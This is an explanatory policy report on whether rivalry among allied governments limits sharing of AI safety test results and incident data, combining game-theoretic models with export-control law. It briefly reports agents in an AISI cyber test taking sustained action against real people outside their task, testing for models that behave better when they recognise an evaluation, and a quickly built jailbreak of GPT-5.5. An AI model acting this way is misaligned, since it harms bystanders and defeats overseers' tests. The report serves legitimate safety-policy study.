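# Does industrial rivalry among allies undermine the sharing of AI safety evaluations and incident data?

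## What allies exchange about AI safety and who exchanges it

The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea are allies, but they compete to build AI industries. Since 2023 their governments have set up public bodies to study the dangers of advanced AI, such as the possibility that it could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. These bodies share some of what they learn with one another. The question is whether the competition makes them share less.

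In one exchange, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, published findings in November 2025 on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to AISI's own list of its work, the testers used a pre-release snapshot, a copy saved before launch. They looked for misalignment, which is behaviour that serves aims the developer did not intend. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes how AISI runs such tests. The testers place a model in simulated work and vary the purpose of the research, the kind of activity, the threat of replacement by another model, and how much the model may do alone. They also check that the model cannot reliably tell the simulation from real use, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

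Anthropic let a foreign government's staff examine an unreleased product. AISI supplied methods it had developed and then published findings. Access, methods and results have different owners, and each owner gives up something different by sharing them.

### Five kinds of information

Allies can share test methods, access to a model, test results, vulnerability reports and incident reports. The most useful guide to the risks of sharing them is *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), a proposal by a researcher at King's College London. Thurnherr judges each item by whether it contains a company's proprietary or sensitive research, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to both is clearly no, the proposal is that an institute should share the item by default. If either answer is clearly yes, the institute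 should not share the item widely, though it might still share it with a trusted ally. It should decide all other cases individually. The proposal covers what institutes should do and has no data on what they have done.

Test methods include question sets, simulated computer networks, the software that runs a test, and techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. Government institutes hold many of them, and institutes with smaller staffs want them because building a good test takes months. Much of this material can be shared with little risk. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, to everyone in April 2024, and Thurnherr placed evaluation standards and software in the share-by-default group. Detailed instructions for a dangerous-capability test are riskier to share, because steps that bring out a model's hacking skill for a tester will do the same for a criminal. AISI's *International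 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for openness about a test's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure". Under that approach, evaluators withhold weapons-related and cyber datasets and what they know about jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. They do this to prevent misuse and to keep test questions out of later models' training data, where they would make the results unreliable.

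Developers control access to their models. Governments want access before launch, and they want more than the public version, because a tester who has only that version learns how the safeguards respond but little about what lies behind them. Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In the cyber tests reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. A developer that grants such access risks exposure of its trade secrets and, at the extreme, theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Its home government may also object. In September 2026 the White House wanted a US review before AISI tested new American models, according to Stan's *White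 House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). It had reversed course by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The risk of sharing test results depends mostly on timing. The tester and usually the developer hold the results, and other governments want them to judge what a new model will let attackers do. Before launch, a competitor could learn from a leak what is coming and which lines of research are working, so Thurnherr would not share such results widely. After launch, the same results move into the case-by-case group. They can still embarrass the developer, and a developer that feels exposed may cooperate less next time.

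AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have shown that they can pool results quickly. On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, they published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. No allied company stood to lose from that comparison, so it is poor evidence of how the two institutes would treat a result that hurt an ally's firm.

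The developer needs a vulnerability report first, to fix the flaw, but every government whose hospitals or ministries run the same product also has a reason to want it. Attackers want it too, so whoever found the flaw takes the greatest risk by sharing the report before a fix exists. OpenAI has said that work with the US standards agency NIST gave it insights into two new flaws affecting its systems. Together, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer an AI agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, until researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique. Separately, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but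 AISI could not verify how well the final version held, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

After an incident, the company or laboratory that ran the system usually knows most about what went wrong, while regulators, other developers and foreign governments want to learn whether the same failure could happen to them. Sharing that knowledge exposes the company or laboratory to lawsuits, lost customers and scrutiny of its security. Thurnherr thought that institutes could freely discuss what counts as an incident, but would keep detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies within a small circle, because they might help a thief break in. In August 2026 AISI disclosed an incident of its own, in which AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk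 cyber tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described its new internet access controls and live monitoring, partly to help others doing similar work.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated public authority, from information sharing, which is a continuous exchange in several directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A country can share information freely and still have no channel for sending incident reports abroad.

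### Who the participants are

AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and it recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This section uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, because the joint work with Britain described above predates the change.

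Of the two institutes, CAISI unexpectedly has fewer resources. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. A count of publications might not show this change, because guidance on methods still comes out. A recent NIST news list, for example, includes a draft on measuring how much AI improves what a person can do, open for comment until February 2027.

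CAISI also has commercial duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its official remit includes voluntary testing agreements, unclassified evaluations and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March include a broader aim among the centre's focus areas, to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". The office that might warn an ally about an American model is thus also instructed to help sell it. This gives the office a motive to withhold warnings, but doesn't prove that it has done so.

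The European Union's counterpart is the European Commission's AI Office, which is both a regulator and a research partner. The EU's AI Act required it to develop codes of practice telling the developers of the largest models how to identify, assess, manage and report "systemic" risks. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that nearly all of those developers were American. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has long helped member states deal with cyberattacks and software flaws.

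Japan launched its AI Safety Institute in early 2024. In its published framework for responding to AI failures, the institute assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and considers whether operators can observe and contain a misbehaving system. Some of this work has reached the United States, where NIST's workshop documents include slides in which the institute proposed that evaluators examine an organisation's readiness for incidents as well as its model. South Korea announced plans for its own AI safety institute at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

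That summit also produced the body now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They have run joint tests and, in July 2026, completed a first guide to good testing practice. At their first meeting, in November 2024, they agreed to share research findings, results of domestic tests and technical tools "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what is appropriate to share.

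Most of the important models are American, including all the most capable systems in the Kimi K3 comparison. Britain has money and experienced testers but needs American companies to give them access. AISI has no legal power to compel this and relies on the developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. Some companies work with both institutes, including Microsoft, which announced its testing partnerships in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

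Companies give AISI their results voluntarily, and this affects what AISI shares with other governments. If AISI passed an American company's results to eight other governments and the company disliked it, the company could send less next time. AISI therefore has a reason to withhold results even if the British government sees no other country as a rival.

### Industrial rivalry and the other causes of silence

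Industrial rivalry here means competition between allied governments for AI companies, investment, chips and market share. It does not include competition between companies or the contest with China. Governments pursue this rivalry with three main tools.

Subsidies are public money for domestic industry. The US Commerce Department recently signed seven letters of intent worth $874 million under the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip-making, according to NIST. A government that has subsidised an industry may not want to publicise its failures. Export controls restrict sending technology abroad, often by requiring a licence, and could cover a model's weights or the technical details that a foreign tester needs. Data localisation laws require data to stay in a country or limit its transfer, which could hold up the records of users' conversations that explain an incident. Rivalry could reduce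 sharing in each of these ways, but evidence is needed to establish whether it has.

Three other causes limit sharing in much the same way. Security secrecy withholds information that could help an enemy or a criminal. Company confidentiality protects trade secrets and reputations. An institute with weak legal powers may also have no information to share, because no one was required to give it any.

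In practice, security and commercial reasons for refusing to share information are hard to separate. Thurnherr's framework has a single heading for "AI leadership and security", so it counts a leak to a terrorist and a leak to an economic competitor as the same kind of harm. An official who refuses a request can cite security when the real motive is commercial, or can have both motives.

If a government hides a document from its own citizens as well as from its allies, rivalry with the allies is unlikely to be the main explanation. For example, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 and had still not made it public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Company confidentiality should likewise restrict sharing with domestic and foreign recipients about equally, and where governments'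 powers are weak, gaps in sharing should appear even between those with no competing industries. Rivalry should lead a government to tell less to an ally with a competing AI industry than to an equally trusted ally without one, and less still when the information would cost a domestic company sales.

### Four measures of sharing

A claim that sharing has declined can refer to whether allies send anything at all, how soon they send it, or how complete it is. The first is the crudest measure. Timing matters because a result that arrives before a model's launch can change the launch, while one that arrives three months later can only help with repairs. Completeness matters because a summary stating that a model "performed well" on a cyber test counts as sharing, but another institute needs the full record of the model's attempts to check the finding.

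The last measure is who receives the information, which may be one ally's testers, all ten members of the Network, or the public. A government can do well on the other three measures and still share with only one partner. AISI's agreements suggest that what it shares depends on the partner. Its 2024 agreement with the US institute covered joint tests and shared access to models. Its agreement with Australia, announced in May 2026, covers research findings and best practice in evaluation, and the published summary does not mention access to models.

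## Arguments and models on whether rivals share safety information

Two decisions in 2026 intensified an old disagreement about whether rivals share safety information. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks, and in September Anthropic reportedly launched another, Mythos 5.1, without first letting AISI test it. Some commentators concluded that competition between countries was starting to undermine the exchange of safety information. Others argue, for reasons that predate both events, that the exchange survives rivalry because both sides benefit from sharing. US officials defend holding back as a way to protect a valuable capability. A fourth group thinks governments erred earlier by letting testing depend on companies' goodwill.

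Economists and political scientists have built formal models that bear on all four positions. Almost all of these models are about competing firms, AI laboratories, or an abstract sender and receiver, rather than allied governments exchanging test results. They still show what would have to be true for each position to hold.

### Rivalry as a threat to sharing

Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, criticised the June ban just after it ended. Its comment *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that limiting foreign access also shuts out allied safety institutes, and so "weakens the evidence base and trusted cooperation" that countries would need in a shared crisis. The comment objects to the volatility of American policy as much as to its protectionism. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1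 decision a "worrying precedent", according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. Anthropic had not explained its decision, so both reactions are interpretations of an event whose cause is unknown.

The simplest theory behind this position is a repeated game. In each round, two governments can each send the other a safety report. A report gives its receiver a benefit v and its sender a loss c, perhaps because it embarrasses a domestic company or reveals a method. If there is only one round, neither government shares, because each avoids the loss by withholding its report, whatever the other does. Now suppose the rounds continue indefinitely, and each government shares until the other first refuses, then stops for good. Sharing gives each government v − c per round,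 while a government that withholds its report gets v once and nothing afterwards. If δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the current one, sharing forever is worth (v − c)/(1 − δ). This is at least as good as withholding only when δ is at least c/v.

With v at 10 and c at 2, sharing can last if δ is 0.2 or more, which even a short-sighted government might manage. If c rises to 8, the threshold rises to 0.8, because the sender loses more by sharing a report that is only as useful as before. Subsidies to the company concerned could raise c in this way.

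The weight δ also includes the chance that the arrangement will still exist next time. A government might value next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's but see only a 70 per cent chance that its partner's policy will last that long. Its effective δ is then about 0.67, enough to sustain sharing when c is 2 but not when c is 8. In effect, the volatility Chatham House complains about would lower δ and the protectionism British officials fear would raise c, and either change could end an exchange on its own.

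Equal payoffs describe the real relationship poorly because the United States leads in models. Suppose that a model-rich country gains only 3 from its partner's report and loses 4 by sending its own. Its net loss is 1 in every round, so sharing isn't worthwhile however much it values future rounds. The partner could change this by offering something better. If good testing methods raised the model-rich country's gain from 3 to 6, sharing could last at a δ of about 0.67. This may be the best argument for AISI's spending on expertise, and it also suggests why partners would share little with an institute that had little to offer.

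The game assumes that each government can see whether the other has shared, but a government that receives no report usually cannot tell whether its partner is hiding a problem or has not found one. Mutual silence is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, meaning that neither government gains by sharing alone. Sharing may therefore never begin, even when δ meets the threshold for sustaining it.

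Rivalry could also make reports vaguer without stopping them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different interests. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Their standard example fits a safety warning fairly well. Suppose the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to match its caution to the danger, but the sender wants to protect its industry and would prefer a response lower by b, the sender's bias. The number of distinct messages, N, must then satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three messages, and a bias of 0.1 allows up to two. At 0.25 only one message is possible, so the report carries no information.

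When b is 0.1, "low" means any danger below 0.7 and "high" means any danger above it. A sender that finds a danger of 0.7 wants a response of 0.6. The receiver assumes the middle of whichever range is reported, so it responds at 0.35 to "low" and at 0.85 to "high". Both responses are 0.25 away from the one the sender wants, so the sender is indifferent between the two messages, and at any lower danger it prefers "low". An ally that hears "low" therefore cannot distinguish a trivial flaw from one at 0.65, and counting the reports exchanged would not reveal this.

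This result depends on the receiver being unable to check what it is told. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such "cheap talk" with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A full log of a model's actions during a test is closer to verifiable disclosure than a one-line summary is. If rivalry harms sharing in this way, allies could limit the harm by exchanging raw records, though raw records are also what a company would least like to share.

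### Safety exchange as a common gain

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, argues that some safety advances give "minimal competitive edge" while serving a common interest, so developers would benefit from sharing them widely. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. The comparison suits the present question because the two companies' home governments also fought for years over aircraft subsidies. But aviation authorities investigate crashes whether or not the manufacturer wants them to, which makes the comparison less reassuring, since the sharing of safety information in aviation does not depend on mutual benefit alone.

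The claim also applies only to some safety work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, were particularly well suited to cooperation. Some other safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also improve a model's performance, so sharing them helps a competitor. Developing software jointly can also give a partner the chance to insert a backdoor. The paper focused on rivals such as the United States and China, so allies should be able to share at least as much.

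Economists faced a similar problem when the US government encouraged companies to pool information about cyberattacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each choose how much to spend on security. If one company shares what it has learned, part of its spending also helps the other. Suppose that each would spend 10 alone and that, with sharing, half of each company's spending carries over to the other. In the simplest version of the model, each then spends 6.67 and is as well protected as if it had spent 10, so enforced sharing leaves both better off.

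However, Gordon and colleagues prove that when companies choose for themselves how much to share, the only equilibrium is no sharing. If company A stops telling B anything while B continues to share, A needs to spend only 5, and B has to go back to spending 10. B has the same incentive to stop sharing. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that the others suffer, minus a fixed refund, but such a scheme is hard to imagine among governments.

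They also assumed that neither company gains when the other suffers a breach, so that they could isolate subtler obstacles. Even without rivalry, their companies share nothing, because each would like to use the other's work without contributing. A government institute could behave in the same way, letting a better-funded partner run the expensive tests and offering little in return. A government's failure to share as much as it promised is therefore weak evidence of industrial rivalry on its own.

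Competition can even encourage sharing. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds customers to the problem and finds that companies share more when their products are closer substitutes. In its model, two companies first decide how much to invest in security and how much to tell each other, and then set prices. Demand for a company's product falls when it raises its price and rises when its rival does. Demand also rises when the rival shares useful security information, because customers trust the whole market more, and falls when the company's own disclosures leak. When company A shares, demand for B's product rises, so B can raise its price, and A then faces less pressure to cut its own. This helps A most when the products are close substitutes, because price competition is then strongest.

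The finding depends on how one company's information affects demand for the other's product. If it reduces demand, the model's only symmetric equilibrium is no sharing. Part of the mechanism also applies poorly to governments, which do not set the price of AI services and have little reason to care about softer price competition. The part about trust applies better. If a failure in one country's model frightens buyers away from all models, every government with an AI industry has a reason to help prevent it, but the incentive reverses if those buyers switch to a competitor abroad.

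So far each player has cared only about its own gains, but governments may also care how much their rivals gain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus its opponent's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. If the repeated game includes the same coefficient, a government that sends a report loses c plus ψ times the benefit v that its rival receives. The threshold for lasting exchange becomes (c + ψv)/(v + ψc). With v at 10 and c at 2, the threshold is 0.2 when ψ is 0, about 0.64 when ψ is 0.5, and 1 when ψ is 1. Exchange is impossible at that point because each side counts the other's gain as an equal loss.

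The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this bleak result holds mainly when there are only two states. With more states, each compares itself with several others, and a gain for any one of them matters less. If a government measures itself against the average of all the others, and two of them exchange reports, the coefficient ψ is divided by the number of other governments. Even with ψ at 1, the threshold falls to about 0.43 among five competitors and to 0.30 among ten, the size of the Network.

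That reasoning fails if a government is concerned about only one of its partners. It also changes if the rival it worries about is outside the group. An American official who worries mainly about China should welcome an exchange that makes both the United States and Britain safer, since both gain on China. The remaining worry is that what Britain learns might leak.

### Capability as a reason for holding back

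That worry is close to the official American case. The June directive described the technology at issue as "essential to the national security of the United States" and cited a flaw that adversaries might exploit, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from RUSI, a London defence institute. The ban nevertheless applied to every foreign national, including those of allied countries. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, another London think tank, argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that relies on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, according to TNW. He called any British AI strategy that depends on AISI for more than the next two years "unserious".

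The best-known theoretical support comes from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which knowledge itself makes a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the teams' enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

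With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because both choose full safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 per cent, because a weak team skimps on safety to catch up. If both know everything, the risk is 42 per cent, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead. On these assumptions, a government that published its laboratories' progress would raise the risk of disaster.

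The ranking changes when the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capabilities and 67 per cent when they also know each other's. The risk is still lowest, at 50 per cent, when teams know neither, but laboratories that test their own models cannot choose that option. Allies are presumably less hostile to each other than adversaries are, so the argument for secrecy may not apply to them.

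The teams in this model also choose their safety only once, so none can slow down in response to another's restraint. Later models let them respond, and secrecy then looks worse. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If each sees the other's progress only after a delay, a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to maintain. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes stopping permanent. If companies are too slow to detect that a rival has stopped, an equilibrium exists in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection mostly helps, but at middling levels of trust it can backfire for a while, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other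 has stopped before stopping itself.

More information does not remove the incentive to race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when the market is above a certain size, companies race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value.

All of these models are about news of capability. A safety warning is a different kind of message, but it may carry the same news. If a laboratory reports that a model got through most of a simulated cyberattack, defenders learn what to prepare for and competitors learn how good the model is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publication leads defenders to take precautions, but it also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory may be ahead, and the rival can respond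 by speeding up its own work. Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have a lead to lose.

In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with proof of a danger report it, compared with 28 per cent of the others, and a rival speeds up after 61 per cent of the warnings. The example partly supports the official case, since disclosure can provoke a competitor and the leader has the most reason to stay silent. But Ding also proves that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings always reduce that risk, even after counting the rival's response. In that case, a leader that stays silent protects its position at the expense of safety. Warnings can raise the risk when laboratories receive some outside reward for issuing them, such as a subsidy.

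In Ding's model, a confidential channel made the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Laboratories could report privately to defenders without the rival's knowledge, though their reports had less reach. The share of public warnings that provoke the rival fell from 61 to 8 per cent, and reporting by advanced laboratories rose to 31 per cent.

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson made a related argument about governments in their 2020 book *Secrets in Global Governance*. A state may have evidence that another country is breaking the rules but keep quiet because disclosure would expose its intelligence sources or its companies' commercial secrets. An international organisation that can receive and protect such evidence lets the state act on it. They examined nuclear inspections, war-crimes trials, and disputes over trade and investment, so their account covers commercial as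 well as military secrets. The drawback is that outsiders cannot easily check evidence they are not allowed to see.

In Ding's model, defenders and rivals are separate, and the confidential report reaches only the defenders. That separation is difficult in AI testing because an allied government is often both. The same ministry may run a testing institute and promote the national AI industry. A protected channel between allies would need to keep warnings from the receiving government's industrial officials, and the sender would have to believe that it did.

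### Voluntary access as the fault

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, drew a different lesson from the Mythos 5.1 report. He wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. On this view, rivalry is secondary, because an institute with only voluntary access can lose it for any commercial, political or personal reason.

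European advocates of technological sovereignty share the diagnosis but propose two remedies that are in tension. One is to require access by law, as the EU's AI Office can for general-purpose models under published rules. RUSI notes, however, that laboratories are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The other is to build domestic models and depend less on American ones. The June cut-off strengthened demand for this in both Britain and the EU.

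In the repeated game, a legal duty works by changing the payoffs. The model-rich country that gained 3 and lost 4 from exchange never shared. If its companies faced a penalty of 5 for refusing, they would do better to disclose even in a single round, regardless of anyone's patience. But the penalty has to come from a government the company cannot ignore, and a company may leave a small market rather than comply. A domestic duty also does not ensure sharing between allies, because a regulator that obtains a test result by law must still decide whether to pass it to an ally, weighing its own v against its own c.

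The effect of a reporting duty also depends on whether reports are public or confidential. In Ding's example, the rival speeds up if it sees at least a 60 per cent chance that the reporting laboratory is ahead. If every laboratory with proof of danger had to publish it, that chance would be 70 per cent, so the rival would always speed up. On Ding's figures, an accident would then be 0.2 percentage points more likely than with no reporting at all. A duty to report in confidence, even to the smaller group of defenders, would lower the probability by 0.4 points. These estimates assume that laboratories keep looking for dangers as hard as before, which they might not do if every discovery created a legal duty.

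Domestic models would have mixed effects on sharing. A country with its own advanced laboratories has more to offer in an exchange, which raises its partners' gain, v. It is also a more serious competitor, which may raise its partners' cost, c. The sovereignty argument is about independence, and a country could become more independent while receiving less safety information from its allies.

### What each position predicts

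Several of the mechanisms in these models could operate at once, but they would produce different patterns of sharing. Industrial rivalry should reduce sharing most between allies whose industries compete, and reduce it further after a government takes a larger stake in its own industry. Free-riding would lead any ally that could rely on a partner's work to submit thin reports, whether or not their industries competed.

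The Singapore position predicts that allies will keep sharing test methods, verification techniques and lessons from failures during a trade dispute, but may stop sharing measurements of a new model's abilities. If they also stopped sharing information that helped no competitor, that would count against this position.

The security argument leads to a similar prediction about capability results, so they are a poor way to tell rivalry from secrecy. Looking at who receives information is more useful. If the concern is leaks, a trusted ally with poor security should be excluded even if it has no AI industry, and a competitor that can protect the information should receive it. If officials create a protected channel and information still doesn't flow, fear of leaks was probably not the main obstacle.

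Those who blame voluntary access expect a regulator with the legal power to demand information to keep receiving it through a political quarrel. They expect an institute without that power to lose access in any quarrel, including one that has nothing to do with industry. As a small example of a loosely related quarrel, TNW reports that the lawyer Preston Byrne suggested Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less.

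Nobody has measured v, c or δ for any pair of allies, so the thresholds above are only as reliable as the values assumed for them. The usual evidence may not help much. In Ding's model, when the reward for reporting rises from a low level, laboratories publish more warnings and rivals speed up more often, but the share of advanced laboratories among those that warn stays at exactly 60 per cent. Someone reading only the published warnings would miss the change. The most relevant data would be the reports that governments decided not to send, which are hard to find.

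The models also treat each country as a single player with one set of interests, but CAISI has mixed duties and companies can decide what a government sees. Whether a lead in AI is worth some extra risk of an accident is a value judgement. A model can show how much risk a government accepts for a given lead, but officials still have to defend that choice.

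## What export-control, secrecy and data-localisation laws allow

In the previous section's models, sharing is a choice, but the law limits that choice for some safety information. Suppose a laboratory in California wants to send a package about an unreleased AI model to government testers in London, Brussels, Tokyo and Seoul. The package contains login details for the model, which runs on American servers, and a table of scores from hacking tests. It also contains 500 conversations from a small user trial, some of them with people in Europe, and a report on a flaw in the software the model uses to operate a computer. The flaw has no fix yet, and the report includes code that exploits it.

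The table shows how the law as of early December 2026 would treat each part. Lawyers would disagree about several of the cells.

| Part of the package | US export control | Official and commercial secrecy | Personal-data and localisation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to the hosted model | Passes on the traditional reading; needs a licence if the Commerce Department writes to the company, as it did in June | Needs the laboratory's consent, though Brussels can demand access once the model is on the EU market | Mostly passes |
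| Test scores | Pass | The laboratory's own scores pass if it agrees; classified US results stop unless Washington releases them | Pass |
| User conversations | Pass, unless they contain controlled technical information | Need the laboratory's consent | Need a legal basis, and for Tokyo probably a contract as well |
| Unpatched flaw | Passes to those who are fixing it; other recipients probably need a licence exception | Needs the consent of whoever holds it in confidence | Passes |

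### US export control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), govern what American companies may send abroad. A company needs a licence only if the regulations cover the item, the company's act counts as an export, and a licence requirement applies to that item for that destination or recipient. Much covered technology goes to allies without a licence.

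The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. The bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. If a Korean engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code at the California laboratory, the laboratory has exported the code to South Korea.

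"Technology" here means only information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A table recording that a model reached step 20 of a 32-step simulated attack shows how capable the model is, but it does not help anyone build a model or carry out the attack. The scores therefore do not count as technology, and neither do most of the conversations, though one in which the model writes working attack code might. A full log of the hacking test could also contain such code, so it may be harder to send than the scores.

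#### Published information, research and standards

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough to qualify. A separate exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for proprietary or national-security reasons.

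Suppose that the laboratory and the London testers develop a new technique for drawing out a model's hacking skills. If they intend to publish it, the technique can qualify for the fundamental-research exclusion from export controls, even if the company sponsoring the work first checks the draft for its own secrets. If they decide to keep it to themselves, it loses that protection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* does not extend the exclusion to technology released to researchers so that they can do the work, so export controls could still apply to the model they tested even if their paper is exempt.

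Ding's private channel depends on a promise of secrecy, but information shared under that promise does not qualify for the two simplest exclusions. The parties may still not need a licence, but someone has to work out whether they do, and a cautious company lawyer may prefer not to send the file.

Allies can also share some test methods under the export-control exclusion for work on technical standards, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) revised in July 2024. Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* lists the conditions: the release must serve a standards-related activity, the item must be uncontrolled or in a permitted category, and the participants must be working on a published standard or intend to publish the result. A standard can be any document that gives guidelines for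 common and repeated use, and the work need not take place in a formal standards body. The Network's guide to good testing practice arguably fits that description, so members could discuss unpublished drafts under the exclusion. They could not use it to share attack code that the United States controls for national-security reasons.

#### The unpatched flaw

The United States controls some technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly software that defeats a computer's protections to extract data or run outside commands. The exploit code in the package may fall into that category. In 2021, however, BIS excluded technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule* (2021) quotes the definition of vulnerability disclosure, which covers communication "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability" with those "responsible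 for conducting or coordinating remediation".

A national cybersecurity agency that coordinates software repairs clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a testing institute does. If AISI wants the exploit to test other companies' models, it is not repairing the original flaw, although its findings might help somebody do so. The laboratory could send the report to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which could then involve AISI. The laboratory could also use Licence Exception ACE, which the Bureau of Industry and Security created in the same rule to authorise many exports of cybersecurity items. ACE's tightest limits on government recipients do not apply to Britain, Belgium, Japan or South Korea.

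BIS adopted the exclusion to carry out a 2017 decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Britain, Belgium, Japan and South Korea are members, which makes it easier to send reports in the other direction too. The unpatched flaw is the part of the package most immediately useful to a criminal, but export law gives it one of the clearest routes abroad. Governments created that route to get flaws fixed, and they have created no equivalent for testing an unreleased model.

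#### The attempt to control model weights

The package contains a login, not the model's weights. If the laboratory had wanted to send the weights, a separate control would have applied for most of 2025 and 2026, at least on paper.

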